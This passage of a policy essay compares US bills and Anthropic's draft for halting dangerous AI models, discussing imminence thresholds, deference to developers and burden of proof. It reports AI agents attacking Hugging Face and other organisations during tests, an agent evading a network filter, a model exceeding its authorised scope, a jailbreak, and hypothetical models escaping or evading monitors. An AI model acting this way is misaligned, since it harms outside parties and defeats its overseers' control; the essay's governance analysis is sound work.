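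The bill sets a second standard for ordinary times. Outside evaluators would assess whether the largest developers have reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, considering the probability and size of both. A model could fail that assessment and remain on sale, because failing it is not a ground for an emergency order. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the bill's ordinary rules, and it describes no power to stop a model except the emergency one. So the bill has a sensible test for whether a model is worth its risks, but the Secretary needs to find an emergency before stopping a model that fails it.

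### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. An evaluator who found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have 72 hours to report it to the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge to halt the model.

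In June, Anthropic called for a power to block models that pose a "significant risk of catastrophic harm", The Next Web reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. That phrase does not require the harm to be near.

Safety advocates criticized the draft. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said it made him "viscerally angry". Shakeel Hashim argued in Transformer that models would be much harder to block under the draft than under the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, was milder, calling the proposal "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading developers had done, but still weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

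The two texts set the same thresholds for deaths and damage, so the thresholds don't explain this difference. Anthropic's reported list of causes is shorter and doesn't mention chemical or nuclear weapons. But the greater obstacle is that the department would have to convince a judge of an imminent danger before it could stop the model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could stop the model on a preliminary view, and the arguments would come afterwards.

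Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft bill in a statement that the blogger thezvi reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, so courts should apply "a meaningful standard". He wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can with urgent workplace or chemical dangers, and agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the figures for deaths and damage came directly from California law, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them.

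thezvi replies that workplace and chemical accidents are ordinary dangers, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be permanent. A regulator should therefore take the model down first and argue later. He adds that even the workplace law Cimino mentions lets a judge issue a temporary order before the employer has been heard. This is a good point against a slow court process, but less so against courts as such, since a judge who can act within hours is not much slower than a Secretary.

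His complaint about the thresholds is weaker. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability, and METR later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. thezvi says such an incident would not trigger anything without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. But the thresholds apply to the harm a model might do, so officials could point to a small incident as evidence of a much larger danger. Cimino also says the draft requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems, so the Hugging Face attack would probably have led to a report. Whether it would have justified a halt depends on how much worse a judge thought the next attack might be.

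Anthropic promised to rewrite the parts of the draft that would override state law. According to Stanciuc, the company admitted that their wording was "not precise enough". Cimino also mentioned work on rules for evaluators and stricter incident reporting, but he did not offer to drop or define imminence. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, published by the law firm Baker Botts (2026) on 5 November, still described the text as an early, private draft.

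### Waiting for an incident

Another House bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) from Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has a different trigger. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model or cut off its users after determining that "a covered incident has occurred". The order would have to be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.

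Unintended conduct by an AI system is a covered incident if it kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. These thresholds are far below those in the FRONTIER Act. A system can also cause a covered incident without doing any damage if it interferes with an instruction to shut it down, hides a capability or action from a monitor, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend in what the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

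The advantage of this approach is that officials only have to establish what happened, which is easier than predicting harm and easier for a company to challenge. For dangers that build up through small failures, such as a model that increasingly evades its monitors, a harmless incident may give enough warning. The approach doesn't work if the first incident is the catastrophe. Under the bill, officials who foresee a biological attack could not order a shutdown beforehand or block a release based on test results.

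The bill also leaves a gap by excluding anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming must take place in a controlled environment, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover agents that leave their environment and attack a real company. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked Hugging Face. A developer in that position would certainly argue that the exclusion applies.

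### The Senate talks

In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Semafor reported that the text was not public, so its harm threshold is known only from people who described the talks. Rozen (2026) reports in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* that the senators were considering a duty of care. The Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm and send government auditors to test its products. The senators were also discussing a role for federal courts if the government wanted to block a model it considered unsafe.

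The word "reasonable" would bring back a test like the one in SB 1047, and Rozen could not determine what would qualify. Cruz said on X that the legislation concerned catastrophic risks "involving biological or nuclear threats", which would leave out cyberattacks and loss of control unless the others persuaded him to add them. A duty of care also doesn't necessarily lead to a blocked release. A court might fine a careless developer but still require proof of a grave danger before stopping its model.

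### The texts side by side

| Text | Operative phrase | Gravity | Probability | Imminence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "unreasonable risk" | Mass casualties, $500 million in damage, or comparable harm | No figure; weighed against the burden of precautions | Not required |
| RAISE Act, first version | "unreasonable risk of critical harm" | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No figure; weighed against the burden of precautions | Not required |
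| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk" | Significant impact, no figure | Actual or reasonably foreseeable effects | Not required |
| FRONTIER Act | "imminent catastrophic risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" | Risk "present or impending" |
| Anthropic's draft | "imminent enumerated risk" | Same figures as the FRONTIER Act | Foreseeable | Required |
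| AI Kill Switch Act | "a covered incident has occurred" | Ten deaths or $100 million in damage; no minimum for loss of control | No forecast needed | Incident must already have happened |
| Senate draft | No public text | Catastrophic risk, according to Cruz | Unknown | Unknown |

As of early December 2026, none of the federal proposals had become law. LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *US HB9925*, listed the FRONTIER Act as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September. The Senate talks had stalled by the end of that month, as Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Any bill that the current Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 expires, so Obernolte, Trahan and Lieu would then have to reintroduce theirs.

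They may find the next Congress more willing. Democrats won both chambers in November, though *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) found it still unclear what form their effort on AI would take. Cruz told reporters he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. President Trump remains an obstacle. In September he said that existing powers were adequate, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reports that he has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Any threshold enacted before 2029 will need his signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

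### Imminence in three cases

#### Published weights

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A hostile group would need about a year to remove the safeguards, obtain materials and learn the laboratory work.

Suppose a group copies a frontier model when it is released and uses it in an attack a year later. If the law requires the harm itself to be near, the regulator cannot act on the day of release. Eleven months later the harm is near, but an order to the developer no longer helps because the group has its own copy. The regulator therefore never has both the legal power and the practical means to prevent the attack.

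Under the looser reading of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act before publication, because the risk is impending even though the attack is not. After publication, an order would also cover modified versions of the model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly act with them, not a stranger who downloaded the file independently. Lieu's bill would not help, because it applies only to companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar, and only after an incident. The test of unreasonable risk handles the case best, since the developer has to consider next year's misuse before it publishes.

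#### A model that escapes

If a model copies itself to outside computers and evades its developer's attempts to stop it, the risk is clearly present. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both list such an escape as a cause, and Lieu's treats it as a covered incident.

The gravity of the harm is harder to show. The model may have done nothing worse than use someone else's servers, yet officials would have to argue that it could go on to kill more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. They would probably know little about its aims and would have to act before they could learn more. Lieu's bill avoids this problem by treating the loss of control as sufficient.

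An order after the escape also goes to the wrong party, because by assumption the developer can't recall the escaped copy. It can still stop running its own copies and stop training new models on the escaped copy's outputs. A regulator would do better to intervene earlier, while the developer is using the model internally and tests show that it tries to evade its monitors. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft both allow a halt to internal use, which even thezvi calls a big improvement. However, a strict imminence requirement would again be a problem, because regulators can seldom tell from a bad test result when, or whether, a model will try to escape.

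#### The disputed release

The dispute over the release concerns an untested patch to the safeguards against biological misuse. A successful attack could easily kill more than 50 people, so the potential harm is clearly grave. Its probability is uncertain because nobody knows whether the patch works or whether a user who got past it could do anything dangerous with the answers.

The release is close, but the harm is probably not, since an attacker would still need materials and months of work. A judge who required the harm itself to be near would refuse to act. If only the risk has to be near, the Secretary could consider a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, and 45 days would be enough to test the patch several times. Officials would first have to offer the developer a chance to cure, which it could do by agreeing to a short delay. If it refused, the Secretary would still have to determine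 that the model *presents* a catastrophic risk, when officials can say only that it might. One patched bypass is weak evidence for that, or for a "substantiated" concern under Article 93, though the EU could at least investigate under Article 92.

An unreasonable-risk test supports waiting, because a few weeks' delay is a modest burden compared with an attack that could kill thousands, even if the attack is unlikely. But this depends on how much waiting would reduce the risk, and a developer with good evidence that its patch works could fairly say that the reduction is tiny.

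### Should the harm have to be near?

The argument for requiring imminent harm is that it limits a dangerous power to emergencies. An official who has to identify a near danger has less room to punish a company for its politics or attitude. This matters because some officials justified the Fable 5 order by complaining about Anthropic's "recklessness". Distant harms are also harder to predict. Within a year, a developer may improve its safeguards, defenders may fix the vulnerabilities that worry officials today, and rival models may make the restriction pointless. If the harm is distant, the government has time to investigate properly, hear the developer and publish its reasons.

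That last argument holds only if a proper investigation can end in a block. Under the FRONTIER Act, as its sponsors summarise it, a slow investigation ends in a fine instead, so a regulator that had completed one would still have to wait for an emergency before it could block a release.

The stronger objection to requiring that a harm be near is that the last chance to prevent it may come long before it happens. This is plainly true of published weights, and it can be true of a model that is about to escape. It is sometimes true of a hosted model too, because the developer can switch off the service but can't take back working instructions that a user has already saved. A nearness requirement therefore protects developers most when a mistake is hardest to undo.

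The workplace law that Cimino cited suggests judging how near a harm is by how long the alternatives to emergency action would take. Under section 13 of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a court can act on a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious physical harm immediately, or before the ordinary enforcement process could remove it. A danger six months away is therefore urgent if ordinary enforcement would take a year, but not if it would take a week.

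For AI, a harm would count as imminent if waiting would remove the last practical means of preventing it. A regulator could then act before a developer publishes dangerous weights, however long an attack using them might take to prepare. With a hosted model, the regulator would usually have to show why monitoring and a later shutdown would not be enough. In the disputed release, it would have to show that someone could obtain dangerous instructions during the few weeks it takes to test the patch.

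This version of imminence would cover far more releases than the strict one, because publishing a model's weights is always irreversible. Congress would therefore have to set a stricter requirement for probability, which the FRONTIER Act addresses only with the word "material". Otherwise a regulator could block any open model by citing a sufficiently grave harm, however unlikely.

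## How far to defer to the developer's technical judgement

Whatever harm threshold a legislature chooses, somebody has to decide whether a particular model meets it. The developer's staff will usually have made that judgement before a regulator sees the model, with more data and time than the regulator will get. The regulator then has to decide how much weight to give the staff's conclusion.

### Learning from an expert and yielding to one

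An official defers to a developer if she has read all the evidence, still thinks the release is too risky, and allows it because the developer's staff disagree. If she reads the developer's test results, checks the reasoning and becomes less worried, she isn't deferring, because the same evidence would have persuaded her even if a stranger had sent it.

Judges have long distinguished between giving weight to an opinion and being bound by it. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court repeated a formula from 1944, under which the weight of a government agency's opinion depends on its thoroughness, reasoning, consistency and anything else that gives it "power to persuade, if lacking power to control". A court that follows this formula may learn a great deal from the agency, but it reaches its own conclusion.

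It can still be sensible for a regulator to defer to the developer. Most people trust weather forecasts without understanding the models behind them, because forecasters are usually right and have no reason to favour predicting good weather. A developer's verdict can also be evidence, but its value depends on how often the developer would give the same verdict if it were false.

Suppose the official thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model's safeguards are inadequate. The developer, which approves 95 per cent of adequate safeguards, then declares these adequate. If it would also approve 20 per cent of inadequate safeguards, her estimate should fall to about 2 per cent (0.02 ÷ 0.875). If optimism or commercial pressure would lead it to approve 80 per cent of them, her estimate should fall only to about 9 per cent (0.08 ÷ 0.935). The developer's verdict can therefore be nearly worthless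 as evidence even if nobody lies, because the developer would probably have approved the safeguards whether or not they were adequate.

Another reason to yield is that the decision may belong to someone else, regardless of how accurate their judgement is. A doctor accepts a competent patient's refusal of treatment even if she is sure the patient is making a mistake. Legal deference often mixes the two reasons, which causes trouble when people apply it to companies.

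### Degrees of deference in American law

In *de novo* review, a judge decides a question as if nobody had decided it before. Courts now review questions of law this way. For forty years they had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute if it was permissible, but *Loper Bright* ended that practice. Bolinder (2026) argues that a court must first decide *de novo* whether an agency has the legal power it claims, and only then ask whether the agency used it sensibly. In the Fable 5 case, a judge would owe the Commerce Department no deference on whether remote use of a model is an export. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, judges would also decide for themselves what "imminent catastrophic risk" means, though they would probably give the Secretary more latitude on whether a particular model poses such a risk.

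Appeal courts use a more deferential test, clear error, for a trial judge's findings of fact. In *United States v. U.S. Gypsum Co.* (1948), the Supreme Court held that an appeal court may reject a finding supported by some evidence, but only if the whole record leaves the court with a "definite and firm conviction that a mistake has been committed". Despite the similar name, this test is much less deferential than a clear-mistake rule, because a firmly convinced judge may reverse a finding even if other competent people would have agreed with it.

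#### Reasoned decisions

When courts review an agency's policy or technical decision, they mostly examine how the agency reached it. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the US government ordered carmakers to phase in airbags or automatic seatbelts. The road safety agency, NHTSA, cancelled the requirement in 1981, before it took effect. Carmakers were planning to put automatic belts in about 99 per cent of new cars, and most of these belts would be easy to detach permanently, so NHTSA concluded that the rule might save few lives at a cost of about $1 billion.

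The justices accepted part of this reasoning. Surveys had found that drivers with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones, but NHTSA doubted that the result would hold for the general public. The Court said that the agency had the expertise to judge how far such studies generalise. But NHTSA had not considered requiring airbags alone, although it still believed that they worked, and all nine justices thought it had to explain why. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly, since an occasional belt user who reattached one would stay protected on later trips without doing anything.

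The Court also said that an agency may act when the data don't settle a question. The agency has to explain the evidence it has, rather than just recite the words "substantial uncertainty", and normally also has to explain why it is acting before looking for more.

#### Predictions at the frontiers of science

Courts defer to agencies most on scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC*, also from June 1983, the Supreme Court reviewed a rule that required officials licensing nuclear plants to assume that permanently buried waste would never leak. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission admitted that this was uncertain. The Court upheld the rule without dissent and said that judges must generally be "most deferential" when an agency makes predictions within its expertise "at the frontiers of science".

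A frontier AI developer might want to rely on that sentence, but the Court had other reasons too. The Commission had used the assumption for a limited purpose and deliberately overestimated other releases of radioactive material in the same calculation. It had also held long hearings and published the main uncertainties. The justices also said it was for Congress, the agencies, state legislatures and ultimately the public to decide whether the country should rely on nuclear power despite such uncertainties.

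Courts have since extended deference to agencies beyond scientific questions. According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges that year to defer substantially to agencies on almost every decision in an environmental review, including its scope.

#### Company directors

The business judgement rule is even more deferential. When shareholders sue over a decision that turned out badly, American courts presume that the directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed that they were serving the company. A judge will normally let the decision stand, even if they think it was foolish.

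Releasing an AI model is a business decision, but the business judgement rule doesn't transfer easily to it. The rule protects directors from people who chose to invest in the company and can sell their shares. It doesn't protect the company from a stranger injured by its product. The rule's presumption in directors' favour also lapses if they had a personal stake in the outcome, and they may then have to prove that the transaction was entirely fair. If the public's interests are the ones that count, a developer always has a personal stake in its own release.

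### When the expert is the regulated company

Courts defer to agencies partly because legislators gave agencies the decision, but nobody gave developers the authority to decide how much risk strangers should bear. A developer's ordinary freedom to sell its products is a good reason to make the government justify an override, but it isn't evidence that the developer's risk estimate is correct.

Even an agency may lack the expertise it is assumed to have. *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted* (2025), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, proposes that courts check whether the decision calls for expertise, whether the agency still has it, whether officials consulted it, whether they had scientific reasons for departing from their experts' advice, and whether they documented the process. The paper's main example is the US Environmental Protection Agency, which announced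 in 2025 that it was losing almost 23 per cent of its staff.

These questions apply equally well to a developer, whose safety researchers are the experts but whose executives make the decision. If the researchers advised waiting and the executives released the model anyway, a regulator who defers to the company is wrongly deferring to the executives instead of the researchers. She can learn of the disagreement only if she sees the internal advice as well as the final report.

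Deference can also accumulate. If an understaffed agency adopts a developer's risk assessment and a court then defers to the agency's expertise, the assessment passes two reviews although nobody outside the company has tested it. According to the Harvard paper, agencies may rely on outsiders' work if they independently judge its reliability. An AI regulator needs enough technical staff to make that judgement.

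### Four reasons to trust the developer

#### Superior knowledge

The people who trained a model know how they built it, which earlier versions failed and which tests gave misleading results. An official who ignored the developers would make worse decisions. But developers can write down and explain most of this knowledge, so it is mainly a reason to listen to them rather than defer to them.

Developers also know more about their models than about how people could use them to cause harm. A government may have classified information about what a hostile group is trying to build, and biologists outside the company may know better which laboratory steps would stop an amateur. Outsiders sometimes know more about the model too, as Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 showed.

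#### Access to the model

Some measurements, such as a search through training data or months of internal use, require access that only the developer has. An evaluator with two weeks and an ordinary account can't reproduce them. But the developer decides how much access to give, so a regulator who defers because outsiders haven't seen the evidence gives the developer a reason to withhold it. The developer's greater access is a good reason to defer only when the developer can't share it, for instance because the data are private or the test takes too much computing power to repeat.

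#### Speed

A developer can switch off a hosted model long before an agency could finish an investigation, which is a strong reason to let developers stop a model without asking anyone. Speed is a much weaker reason to let them release one without a check, since the developer usually sets the release date. Competition further weakens the case for unchecked release, because a company that expects a rival to launch next week has a reason to stop testing today, even if its staff would have preferred another month.

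#### Reputation

Developers want to avoid disasters that would destroy their business, and this probably prevents a good deal of carelessness. This incentive is strongest when customers can see the damage and trace it to the product. But a biological attack might take years to prepare, and investigators might never learn which model the attackers used. The company also can't lose more than it is worth, even if the harm to others is far greater.

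Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, calls this kind of mismatch "authority without consequence". The phrase is useful, though Wang works for a company, is promoting his own framework, and writes mainly about businesses that use AI. He accepts that developers are often the first to see dangers in their models, and that strong checks before release are justified.

To avoid conflicts of interest, Anthropic's policy bars an outside organisation from reviewing its Risk Reports if the organisation, the people doing the review or their superiors have a financial interest in Anthropic. The company's chief executive has such an interest and so would not meet this requirement.

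### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Aviation has tested deference to a manufacturer more thoroughly than any other industry. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it, but the law lets it delegate much of the work. For the 737 MAX, Boeing employees checked parts of the design on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The arguments for delegating were familiar: Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, the FAA had too few people, and no manufacturer wants its planes to crash.

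Boeing developed the 737 MAX in a hurry to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The plane's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The original version of MCAS could act on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

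In its final report of September 2020, the majority staff of the House transportation committee blamed Boeing's technical assumptions, its management's lack of openness and "grossly insufficient" FAA oversight. Boeing had assumed that pilots would react to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 company survey of employees who did the FAA's work, 39 per cent of respondents said they perceived potential undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging. An international panel of regulators had concluded in 2019 that the FAA did not know enough about how MCAS worked, partly because Boeing's documents never presented it as one complete system.

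Missing information doesn't fully explain why the FAA let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash. After that crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about fifteen more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency warned pilots but did not ground the aircraft while Boeing worked on the software. By then the FAA had its own estimate of the danger, and it still had to decide how much of that risk passengers should bear until the software was fixed.

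Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that act without a pilot's command. The FAA approves the individual employees who work on its behalf, assigns them advisers from its own staff, and can penalise managers who interfere with them. Before delegating certain findings about a critical design feature, the FAA must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave.

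The reform did not fix Boeing's safety problems. In January 2024 a door panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight, and a month later a group of experts set up under the act reported that Boeing's senior managers and its other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture. But the FAA has shown that it can withdraw trust and later restore it. It stopped letting Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume part of that work, with Boeing and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

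Aviation has decades of accident data and detailed design standards, so the FAA could have caught Boeing's error with existing methods. But an AI regulator often has no settled method to apply. That is a poor reason to give AI developers more deference than Boeing got, because their safety staff are in a weaker position than Boeing's delegated employees, who at least had a formal duty to the FAA.

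### What developers did in 2026

Developers held back some models in 2026. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI had already paused some training of its latest models for two weeks over the summer. Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model because of safety and security concerns.

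A regulator should usually accept a developer's own finding that its model is too dangerous to release. The finding costs the company money, so it is unlikely to be wishful thinking. That risk is greater when a developer finds that its model is safe, because the company can then make money by releasing it.

The same companies also missed serious failures. According to OpenAI's incident report, the company worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. At the end of July, according to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. In September, an OpenAI agent got past a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India. OpenAI detected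 this incident, stopped the training run and paused much of its other work with its most capable models.

These failures show that staff at both companies were wrong about whether their models were properly contained, even though they had better knowledge and access than any outsider. A claim that a safeguard works therefore needs evidence, even when the people who built the safeguard make the claim. Because the failures happened during testing and training, they don't directly show that any release was a mistake.

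The record can't show how often developers judge correctly. Most of what outsiders know comes from the companies, and they can't count the risky releases that executives quietly approved or the dangers that staff quietly fixed. Some of the restraint came after the Hugging Face attack, when politicians and journalists were watching closely, so it may be weak evidence of what companies do unobserved. The record also doesn't show that a regulator would have done better. Government testers examined Fable 5 before its release, and nothing public suggests that they found Amazon's jailbreak.

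#### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's change of policy suggests that a developer's safety commitments can depend on what its rivals do. In the October 2024 version, Anthropic kept its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. It dropped this commitment in the February 2026 rewrite, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

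The company now promises to delay in only two situations, both involving models past its threshold for automated AI research. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until it matches them. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Anthropic announced in November that it had met the threshold, so the first promise may already matter, but OpenAI is so close behind that it would be hard to show that no rival will soon catch up.

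Anthropic's argument may well be right for a company acting alone. It is also a reason for a regulator not to adopt the company's conclusion, because a regulator with power over all of Anthropic's rivals can make them wait, which Anthropic can't do. The regulator and the company could agree on every measurement, and on the probability of a catastrophe, and still reasonably disagree about whether to release the model.

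### Different questions, different deference

A decision to release a model involves several judgements, and the developer's advantage over the regulator varies between them. When only the developer's staff can make a measurement, such as how often a classifier blocked a known set of dangerous requests, the regulator should normally accept the result if the staff have recorded their method and she sees no sign of error. Repeating every test would take time she needs for harder questions.

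A developer needs to explain more when it predicts real-world behaviour from those tests. The approach in *State Farm* fits this well. The regulator allows for expert judgement about how far a result generalises, but expects the developer to have considered the obvious alternatives and to explain why it isn't collecting more evidence.

The regulator should listen to the developer's views on how much risk the public should bear, but she should not defer to them. The developer's staff may know a lot about the benefits of a release, and they should present that evidence. But being good at estimating a risk doesn't entitle anyone to impose it on other people. The regulator isn't entitled to choose the acceptable level of risk herself either. She should apply the level that legislators have set, which is another reason to want a clearer term than "material" in the FRONTIER Act.

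Technical and moral judgements are hard to separate. When a developer's staff rate a risk as "low", they estimate a probability and also suggest that it is small enough to accept. A classifier's setting reflects a choice about how many harmless requests to refuse to stop a harmful one. People can also exploit the confusion between the two kinds of judgement. *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* (2015) cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's argument that agencies have many incentives "to cloak policy judgments in the garb of science". Companies have at least as many incentives to do this as agencies do.

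A regulator can rely less on the developer's judgement by asking for findings in a form that lets her apply her own threshold. "Our classifier missed 3 of 1,000 attempts by experienced testers" is more useful than a risk rating of "low". This won't work for every risk, and a precise figure can make a poor test look reliable, but it at least lets her distinguish what the developer measured from the developer's opinion.

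In the disputed release, the developer's staff can check in an afternoon whether the patch blocks the exact prompts that the evaluator used, and the regulator should accept their answer if they send her the logs. The developer can only predict whether the patch also blocks variations on those prompts, so it would need to describe the variations its staff have tried and explain why it won't wait a few weeks for somebody else to try more. The launch is five days away, which explains the hurry but isn't evidence that the patch works.

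Government biologists may know more than the developer about whether a novice could turn the model's answers into a weapon. The rating of "low" also doesn't settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The regulator could therefore accept every measurement the developer made and still object to the release. But neither side would have much evidence about whether the patch works.

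## Who must prove what before and after release

Because there is so little evidence about the patch, the outcome of the dispute over the release depends on which side must provide more and which side loses if neither does.

### Producing evidence and persuading with it

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence to make the question worth deciding. The burden of persuasion, which is what "burden of proof" usually means, is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and the side that bears it loses if the decision-maker remains unsure.

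Until 1994, the US Labor Department awarded benefits to coal miners claiming lung disease when the medical evidence was evenly balanced. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries*, because the law on formal agency hearings puts the burden of persuasion on whoever asks for an order. After the ruling, a miner could produce plenty of evidence and still lose if it was no stronger than the evidence against the claim.

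Exact ties are rare, but the burden of proof matters over a much wider range when the two sides face different standards. Suppose one law requires a developer to show with 95 per cent confidence that its safeguards are adequate, and another requires the regulator to show that they are more likely than not inadequate. Both laws allow the release if an official puts the chance that the safeguards are inadequate below 5 per cent, and both block it if the chance is above 50 per cent. Between those figures, the first law blocks the release and the second allows it. Most serious disputes will probably fall in that range, since developers seldom plan to release a model that nearly everyone considers dangerous.

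### The same release under two regimes

Under an approval regime, the regulator can delay the release without proving that the patch fails. She only has to say that the developer hasn't shown that it works.

Under a suspension regime, she needs evidence against the patch. She has none, so the model goes on sale on the fifth day, even though the facts are the same.

The regimes also affect a developer's incentive to test. A developer waiting for approval loses money every day, so it will hurry to have the patch tested and give the testers the access they need. Once the model is on sale, the developer has less reason to test, because it gains little if the patch passes and could lose a lot of money if it fails. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) make the general point in *An FDA for AI?* that companies test more under an approval regime, because the regulator usually wants more evidence than they would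 have collected themselves.

### How medicines are approved

The United States first tried a suspension regime for medicines. A 1906 law let the government inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but it didn't let the government require companies to test them. In 1937, S.E. Massengill sold a liquid antibiotic, Elixir Sulfanilamide, after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained diethylene glycol, a poison used in antifreeze. According to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models that draws on this history, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the medicine, but more than 100 people died.

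Congress responded in 1938 by requiring companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but a company could go ahead if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the FDA officer who reviewed thalidomide from 1960, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She couldn't have proved that the drug was dangerous, but under that law she could insist that the company had not yet shown it to be safe. By the time the company withdrew its application in 1962, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects in thousands of children. Congress then changed the law so that a company needed the FDA's explicit approval before selling a new drug.

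Today a company tests a drug on animals, then on a small group of people for toxicity, and then on larger groups of patients for safety and effectiveness. The FDA follows the trials, can inspect the company's data and sites, and may ask for more studies. By law it must refuse a drug if the company has not done "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", or if there is "insufficient information" to determine whether the drug is safe. The company must therefore both do the tests and show that the drug is safe, and gaps in the evidence count against it. How safe a drug must be depends on what it treats, so the FDA accepts serious side effects in a cancer drug that it would not accept in a cold remedy.

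### How aircraft are certified

An aircraft manufacturer must also prove its case, but it knows much better than a drug company what it has to prove. The manufacturer and the FAA begin with a written list of requirements, called the certification basis. In the examples *Certified Safe* gives, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and a twin-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 per cent once it is 400 feet above the runway. The FAA adds special conditions for unusual features, and the Airbus A380 had 32 special conditions.

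The manufacturer then plans a test for each requirement, runs it and submits the results. The FAA can watch the tests, repeat a sample of them and have its own pilots fly the aircraft. The two sides may still argue about the results, but they have already agreed on what counts as a good one. In the disputed release, nobody agreed beforehand how long a patch should withstand attack before it counts as a fix, which is partly why the evidence seems thin.

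### Who carries the burden after approval

Under the rule that the FDA and the courts apply, the agency must first produce new evidence that raises serious questions about a drug's safety if it wants to withdraw the drug on that ground. The manufacturer must then persuade the agency that the drug is safe. The burden of persuasion therefore stays with the manufacturer after approval, though it can leave the drug on the market during the dispute.

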